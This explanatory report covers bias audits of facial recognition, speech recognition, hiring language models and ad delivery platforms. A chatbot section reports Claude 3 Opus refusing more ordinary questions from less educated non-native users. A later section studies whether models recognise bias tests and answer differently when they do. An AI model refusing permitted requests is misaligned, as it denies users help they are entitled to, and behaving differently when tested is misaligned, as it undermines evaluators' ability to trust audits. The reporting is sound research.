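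NIST still tests the algorithms that developers submit. According to its *FRTE Demographics* page, NIST staff compare high-quality portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. They set each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 of all such pairs match wrongly. Then they calculate the false match rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and divide the highest rate by the lowest. A ratio of 1 would mean an impostor had the same chance of success in every group. NIST last updated the results in March 2025.

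The two kinds of error have different main causes. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. For example, poor lighting can hide the features of dark-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, because the program gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. According to NIST, this can happen when developers train a program on too few faces from a group.

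### How one threshold gives groups different error rates

A small shift in scores can produce a large difference in error rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group, and average 0.40 in group A and 0.45 in group B. A threshold of 0.80 is four standard deviations above group A's average but only three and a half above group B's. About 1 pair in 32,000 exceeds it in group A, compared with 1 in 4,300 in group B.

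A database search gives the program many chances to make a mistake. If $f$ is the false match rate for one pair and the program makes $N$ independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Here are the results for a search through 1,000 photographs of other people from the same group.

| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Difference | Ratio |
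|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 21% | 74% | 53 points | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 3.1% | 21% | 18 points | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.8 points | 9.2 |

A stricter threshold reduces false positives in both groups and narrows the absolute difference between their rates, but increases the ratio. A critic who quotes the ratio and a vendor who quotes the difference may therefore be describing the same results. An operator could equalise the false positive rates by using a threshold of 0.80 for group A and 0.85 for group B, but the program would need a record of each person's group, and it would miss more true matches in group B.

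Some search programs do not compare photographs one pair at a time, so the formula does not fit them. NIST says testers have to measure group differences in those programs by running actual searches.

### The UK police search tests

British police use facial recognition software from the company Cognitec to search a national database of about 19 million photographs of people held in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

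The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody photographs. It balanced the custody photographs to include about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, black and white women, and Asian, black and white men. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

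| Threshold | Right person found (all groups) | False positives: black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table groups results by the volunteer in the searched photograph, and most of the people the software wrongly returned belonged to the same group as the volunteer. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.0 percent for Asian women and 5.3 percent for Asian men. Averages by race alone would have hidden the main problem, because nearly all the false positives for black people at that threshold came from searches for women.

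News reports said that black women's false positive rate was almost 100 times that of white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row and is unreliable, since 0.1 percent of the searches for white women is only about one search. At 0.75, where white women had more false positives, the ratio was 12. There was clearly a racial gap, because the difference between white volunteers and the others at 0.80 was far too large to be due to chance.

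At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed 13 percent of the black volunteers, 9 percent of the white volunteers and 2 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database. A miss is better than a false positive for someone who would be wrongly suspected, because it produces no suspect, but it may not be better for the victim of a crime.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who comes under suspicion. The laboratory estimated which groups the top-ranked wrong candidates would come from, at a threshold of 0.70, if the searched photographs matched the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women were 1 percent of those arrested but would be 9 percent of the wrong candidates. For Asian men the figures were 7 and 27 percent, and for white men 69 and 29 percent. If the police searched for equal numbers from each group, black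 women would be 37 percent of the wrong candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

Two features of the test probably make the software look more accurate than it is in use. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software many more chances to make a false match at any given threshold.

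### What the police did about it

The Home Office said that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of test searches in which that person was in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The police were therefore probably using a threshold at which the gaps between groups were large, although the Home Office said the problem arose in "a limited set of circumstances".

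Police leaders had already tried a stricter setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects and succeeded in having the change reversed. The stricter threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent, according to Briefly's summary of their article. Those figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, which the police would need to know to judge how much the stricter setting hindered their work. In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as necessary to protect the public.

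Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner called the delay "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

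The Home Office had meanwhile bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same images and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Every pair of photographs of the same person scored at least 3,981, and the highest score for a pair showing different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors in any group. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, all the fairness measures can agree when prediction is perfect, as it was on these images.

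Differences returned when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 percent for black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though the racial differences were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 97 percent of the Asian volunteers, 95 percent of the white ones and 93 percent of the black ones. The replacement is clearly better, but its perfect result came from good photographs of a few hundred people. With poorer pictures or a larger database, the two sets of scores may overlap, and then no threshold would avoid all errors.

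The Home Office also relied on human checks, saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every potential match and that police always look for further evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well those checks work, but the police inspectorate later examined them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the inspection, says that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match, and that officers had relied too heavily on the software in a small number of cases. The inspectors also said the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In the same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent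 watchdog.

### Whether better software removes the gaps

The industry's main objection is that studies of many algorithms reveal little about the best ones. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) that NIST's 2019 study identified six suppliers of search software with "undetectable" differences in false positives, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. The group argues that no supplier could have achieved this if bias were inherent in face recognition. It accepts that most of the algorithms had higher false positive rates for some groups, but notes that the more accurate ones generally had smaller gaps.

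The Idemia result and the progress after *Gender Shades* both support this argument. In practice, the error rates depend on which software an agency has and how it sets the threshold. Biometric Update found that British police were still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the site that its upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

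Even good facial recognition software can have error rates that differ between groups when the match threshold is low. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that London's police use to scan crowds. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that black people had significantly more false positives than Asian or white people at lower thresholds.

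An agency also cannot take a safe threshold from another product, because each company's software scores on its own scale. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch accused Essex Police of justifying its threshold of 0.6 with the tests of NEC's software while using a different company's product. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force paused its live scanning after finding possible accuracy and bias risks.

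Poor photographs explain many false negatives, as defenders also argue, but NIST's false positive tests use high-quality portraits and still find differences between groups. Image quality can contribute to false positives too. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a New Zealand government test in which the rate of wrongly accepted matches varied for Māori and Pasifika people. Officials who reviewed the images attributed this at least partly to their quality, though the report does not treat it as the whole explanation. An agency that searches with poor photographs is responsible for the resulting errors, whether the camera or the algorithm causes them.

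### Speech and chatbots

Researchers use the same design for other systems whose answers they can check. For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through speech-to-text products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They compared the output with human transcripts and counted the words the software got wrong, left out or added. These errors averaged 35 percent of the words for black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap remained when they compared black and white speakers saying identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it.

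Chatbots are harder to test because many questions have no single right answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara used multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They placed a short invented biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, country and command of English. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately for some of the less educated or non-native speakers. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11 percent of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with about 4 percent with no biography. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the exact figures are out of date. The biographies also stated users' backgrounds outright, which in ordinary use a chatbot would usually have to infer from how people write.

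## Paired tests: identical applications under different names

An accuracy test compares decisions with the right answers, which are rarely known in hiring. A paired test can work without them because its two applications differ only in the name or another sign of group membership. The right decision is therefore the same for both, even if no one knows what it is.

The method also partly answers the objection that disparity is not discrimination. An employer who selects white applicants more often than black ones can point to differences in their qualifications, but in a paired test the qualifications are the same. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), note that it is disparate treatment under US law if an applicant's perceived race or sex influences an employer's decision to contact them. They add that it is unclear whether statistics from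 such tests would be enough to win a lawsuit.

### Field experiments on employers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50 percent more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base callback rate of 6.5 percent.

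Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 125 jobs per company in different counties. For each job, they sent four pairs of applications, with a distinctively black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers responded to 24 percent of the 83,000 applications within 30 days. A black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the rate for black names. This proportional gap was much smaller than in the 2004 experiment, perhaps because very large companies are less biased or because they responded to a far larger share of applications.

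Companies differed widely around the average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the responses that black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against them. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero does not rule out discrimination by individual companies.

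Software may have made some of these decisions, since the companies took applications through their websites. But the gaps were similar whichever outside firm's software ran the website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

### The same test on language models

Early name tests on language models mostly found biases like those of human employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, the models' advice was least favourable for names associated with black women. In another, models that wrote hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern changed with the wording of the request. A third test, with 750,000 requests, found that recommendations on hiring and salary favoured names typical of white women.

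Gao and colleagues followed the design of the 108-company experiment but replaced the employers with language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They also compared men's and women's names on all but one of the models, using 48,048 pairs.

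In the table, positive gaps favour white names or men, negative gaps favour black names or women, and "n.s." marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Only the white name advanced | Only the black name advanced | Racial gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
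| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
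| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Only the pairs that a model splits affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, which cancel out. The callback gap is therefore:

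$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212, \text{ or } 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be luck. If the names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and both counts would be close to 698. The test measures how uneven the split is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

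Here $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, and subtracting 1 adjusts slightly for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about one test in twenty, and would almost never produce one near 186.

No later model favoured white names; nine favoured black names by a statistically significant margin and four showed no clear gap. With 14 models tested, one or two gaps may be significant by chance, and the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for this. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

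Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule easily, so a paired test can find unequal treatment that an audit based on impact ratios would miss. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of all candidates, so its impact ratio for black names was about 0.98. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail the rule, because it advanced about 22 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women, a ratio of about 0.79.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably first reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, both released in 2026, still favoured black names by more than a point. The researchers did not test the explanation, and their evidence for the older bias comes from a single model.

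A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applications different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 12 percent of the total, but these differences favored each group almost equally often. Some may be random, since a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Others may come from the effects of particular names, which cancel out across the group.

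A gap that favours black or female candidates is also unequal treatment. Title VII protects white people and men too, and a white candidate whom a model rejects because of a name has the same complaint as a black candidate would. Such a gap would not reliably offset human bias, because the people who gain from it are not necessarily those whom other employers turned away. Human discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, so a model that gave black applicants the same small advantage everywhere would do too little at those companies and too much at many others. If many employers used that model, the same white applicants could also lose out repeatedly.

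### How the test itself affects the result

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. If that were true in general, the form of the question could explain why name tests disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the pattern held in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency).

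The study took 12 applications for each kind of decision and combined each one with 40 names that signalled race and sex. It had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, and rank them in sets of four. Including all additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

The researchers compared black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. They made these four comparisons for each of three decisions and three forms of question, for a total of 36. Even without any bias, about two of the 36 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so the researchers applied a correction, after which none was significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. Black names may have had an advantage in the hiring ratings, but it was only 0.05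 points on the five-point scale.

Such a null result is informative only if the test could have found a gap. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error included zero. The method reliably detected large disparities but not the small ones in dispute.

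Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a gap simply because there is too little data. In an equivalence test, researchers choose in advance the size of gap they want to exclude, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps from the charity study as their margins. For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, or one place lost in every 15 rankings.

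For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty for black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. The researchers disclose that they collected most of these rankings after seeing the first result, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than a test planned in full beforehand. For lending and triage, the tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty as large as the one in the charity study could still exist in either.

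The order of the applications mattered at least as much as race or sex. The first candidate in a list gained 0.11 positions on average. On a common scale, that was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the data were not sufficient to establish that the order effect was truly larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger effect in the other direction. They gave four other models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four chose the better candidate more often when that candidate came second, and two of them usually chose the weaker candidate when the better one came first. An employer can't assume that either position is an advantage, and an auditor who doesn't rotate the order may mistake its effect for bias.

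Auditors can also spoil a paired test by accident. After Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, black applicants seemed to receive much lower ratings because a scheduling error had attached black names to weaker applications more often than white names. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a bias test may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. To measure how often models recognise such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran took requests they had sent earlier, showed them to the models and asked what each was for. When the four applications in a set were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also ranked the four candidates as equal every time.

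This obvious version of the test provides no evidence either way about whether the models were hiding a preference. The models also gave equal ranks whenever four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those requests bias tests just as often. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when four people have the same qualifications.

The researchers also used a disguised version that mixed strong and weak applications. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models described only 2 percent of these requests as bias tests. When a question listed a fairness test among several possible answers, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised sets, but they also chose it for 74 percent of similar sets with no demographic difference, probably because it was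 offered. The disguised rankings showed no significant racial gap, so the models' ability to recognize a bias test is unlikely to explain the null result.

It is also doubtful that recognizing a bias test explains the results of Gao and colleagues, who showed the models one candidate at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked about single applications without suggesting an answer, the models never described them as bias tests. But the two studies used mostly different models and different instructions.

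### Penalties for dialect

An applicant's way of writing can also reveal race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models with tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. They paired 2,019 of the tweets with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers gave the models one version or the other, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer.

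The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook and guard, and least with jobs such as professor and economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 69 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62 percent of those who used standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not fully explain the results.

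The same models could appear unbiased when race was explicit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated only positive adjectives with African Americans, but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, which was not trained on human feedback. Training on human feedback made the model's explicit descriptions of African Americans more favourable but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect.

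The models in that study are now old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They asked the models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated the African American English tweets worse, but most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

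Two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, favoured black names in Gao and colleagues' test. Llama-3.1-8B favoured them the most of all 14 models, yet it rated African American English as less intelligent and less articulate. So a favourable result on names does not show how a model will treat other signs of race.

The dialect evidence is also limited, because the models judged tweets rather than job applications, and Kondapally and colleagues measured trait ratings rather than hiring decisions. An employer could also argue that command of standard English is a qualification for some jobs, an argument that doesn't apply to names. It might justify a lower rating for written English, but not for intelligence when the two texts mean the same thing.

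### The wording of job adverts

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advert as well as the candidate. They told six small models each candidate's race or sex outright and asked for a recommendation score from 1 to 10. Some adverts used inclusive language, such as a promise of bias-aware evaluation. Others, for the same jobs, used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can favour people who resemble the existing staff.

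| Candidate's race | Score with inclusive advert | Score with "cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that "cultural fit" wording penalises candidates who are not white, because their scores fall the most when it replaces inclusive wording. But white candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of advert. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive adverts had given the other groups. Applicants compete for the same job, so the differences between groups within each advert matter more than the drop between adverts.

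The results for sex need the same caution. Women's average score fell from 7.53 with adverts that used words such as "supportive" to 6.72 with adverts that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's average fell from 7.11 to 6.85, a change that was not statistically significant. Women therefore scored only 0.13 points below men with the competitive wording, and 0.42 points above them with the supportive wording. The experiment does show that an employer can change how a model ranks groups by rewriting the advert.

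### Interviews and pay

A model can also treat the same person differently in different decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. On average, every model's estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the men's versions. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

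However, the versions differed in more than the name. The men's résumés contained descriptions such as "technical lead", and the women's had ones such as "people manager". The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés and four models, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns.

Descriptions typical of men's résumés raised the pay estimate in every model. With the descriptions held constant and the models acting as ordinary recruiters, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of the four models. When the researchers told the models to act as senior experts with fairness training, the effect of these markers was significant in only one model. Where their effect was clear, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the total pay gap.

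DeepSeek was one of the models that estimated higher pay under a man's name, whereas in Gao and colleagues' test a DeepSeek model advanced more women to interview. The two studies may have used different versions, but the findings do not contradict each other, because a model can recommend a woman for an interview and still suggest a lower salary for her. An audit of one decision is therefore not evidence about the other.

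### What a null result shows

A name test may find no gap because the names signalled race too weakly. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how reliably their models inferred race from a name. Names also suggest class, which may strengthen or weaken a reaction to race. In Keita and colleagues' study, four models correctly identified almost all the black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions of the résumés, but those versions also mentioned affiliations and, for some groups, languages. The models identified only 8 percent of the white versions, and for most of the rest they answered that they could not tell. If a model doesn't recognize the "white" names as white, the test compares black names with names that don't suggest any particular race to the model.

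A change of surname can also coincide with a large change in one person's score even when the group average barely moves. Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames to their résumés, including some associated with historically disadvantaged castes and tribes, and found no significant overall effect on scores. But one résumé, which GPT-OSS-120B had scored 85 out of 100 under both "Pooja Nadar", a surname from the disadvantaged group, and "Pooja Duraisamy", fell to 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy after the researchers removed two qualifications. They looked for such examples afterwards and found others in the opposite direction, so the examples do not demonstrate caste bias.

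The instructions in these experiments are also much simpler than those an employer would use. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models three to five sentences of instructions and, wherever possible, switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models do before answering. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates, which is four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test. This is a reason to doubt that gaps that are small under simple instructions will stay small when employers use the models.

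The product an employer buys may behave differently from the underlying model, because it may add its own instructions, remove names before the model processes an application, or combine the model's output with other scores. Pymetrics's models scored how people played games, so an auditor would have learned nothing about them by changing names. To learn how names affect a hiring tool's results, an auditor has to test the whole tool with the employer's own settings, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

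Even a perfect paired test would miss an important kind of discrimination, in which a requirement applied to everyone excludes more of one group. The Supreme Court ruled Duke Power's diploma requirement unlawful in 1971, but a paired test would not have detected the problem. Two applicants with the same schooling would have received the same answer whatever their race, so the callback gap would have been zero. Fewer black applicants had the diploma, and a paired test can't measure the effect of that difference because it holds schooling constant.

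## Experiments on live advertising platforms

Discrimination can also happen before anyone applies for a job, because people who never see the advert are unlikely to apply. On a site such as Facebook, the company's software decides who sees each advert. Outsiders can test that software without the company's help by buying adverts with the same audience, budget and timing, then using the platform's reports to see who received each one. The design resembles a paired test with names, except that the auditor varies the advert rather than the name, and the subjects are real users.

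### How a platform chooses who sees an advert

An advertiser writes the advert, picks an audience and sets a budget. Whenever someone in that audience opens the site, the platform holds an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that person. On Facebook, which belongs to Meta, the advert with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

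$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job advert has a bid of 10 and a quality score of zero, and that Meta expects 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women to click on it. Its total value is 0.30 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 0.25 for everyone, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real auctions vary more than this, but a modest difference in predictions can still produce a very uneven audience, even if the employer wanted to reach both sexes.

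Auditors run several adverts at once and compare their audiences. The share of women who saw a single advert isn't enough to show bias, because more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women. Adverts run together face the same users and the same competition, so any difference between their audiences that is too large to be chance must come from how the platform handles their content. Companies that test two versions of an advert run into the same effect, which *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) calls divergent delivery.

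### Job and housing adverts on Facebook

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) advertised 11 kinds of job on Facebook, with links to real listings. They ran five versions of each advert, with different pictures, for 24 hours.

Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw each advert, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and about 890,000 black voters from another, and asked Facebook to show the adverts only to those people. Facebook reported views by region, so a view in Raleigh indicated a white user and a view in Charlotte indicated a black user.

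The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent black. The racial figures are less certain than the figures for sex, because all the white users lived in one set of regions and all the black users in another. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work, whatever their race, the taxi adverts would show the same racial skew.

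For housing adverts, Ali and colleagues removed that problem by running each advert a second time with the regions swapped. White users made up an estimated 27 percent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 percent for cheap houses to buy. A plain advert that linked to Google reached roughly the same racial mix as the luxury rentals, so the difference came from Facebook steering the adverts for cheap houses towards white users.

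The budget alone also changed who saw an advert. In tests of identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advert with a small budget loses the auctions to reach them. A small employer may therefore reach fewer women even if the platform's predictions are the same for both sexes.

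### Separating qualifications from skew

Facebook could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. US law lets employers aim adverts at qualified people, though not at a race or sex. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to which this defence does not apply, advertising pairs of jobs that require the same qualifications but are at employers whose workforces differ.

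One pair of adverts was for driving jobs at Domino's, which delivers pizza, and Instacart, which delivers groceries. About 98 percent of Domino's drivers are men, according to a report on its British stores, while more than half of Instacart's drivers are women. The two jobs require the same qualifications, so if a platform shows the Instacart advert to a larger share of women, differences in qualifications cannot be the reason.

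The researchers ran both adverts at the same time, to the same audience of roughly equal numbers of men and women, with a budget of $50 each. The text and pictures gave no hint of sex. They repeated the test on three audiences and on two platforms, Facebook and the professional network LinkedIn. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so they inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race. Here is one of the LinkedIn runs:

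| | Domino's advert | Instacart advert |
|---|---|---|
| Views by men | 241 | 194 |
| Views by women | 233 | 232 |
| Views with sex unknown | 332 | 331 |
| Women's share of known views | 49% | 54% |

The five-point gap could be due to chance, because its $z$ of about 1.6 is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With so few views, only a gap of about 6.5 points or more would have been significant.

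On Facebook, the Instacart advert reached a significantly larger share of women in all three runs. The same happened with software engineering jobs at Netflix, where women hold 35 percent of technical posts, and Nvidia, where they make up 19 percent of all staff. It also happened with sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealership. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap. The ninth was barely significant, which could easily happen by chance in nine tests. LinkedIn may still have a skew too small for these samples to detect.

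An advertiser's choice of goal can also affect the result. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advert, as an employer seeking applicants would. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for every kind of job. So the request for likely applicants caused part of the skew, but Facebook's software produced some even without it.

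### Adverts for colleges

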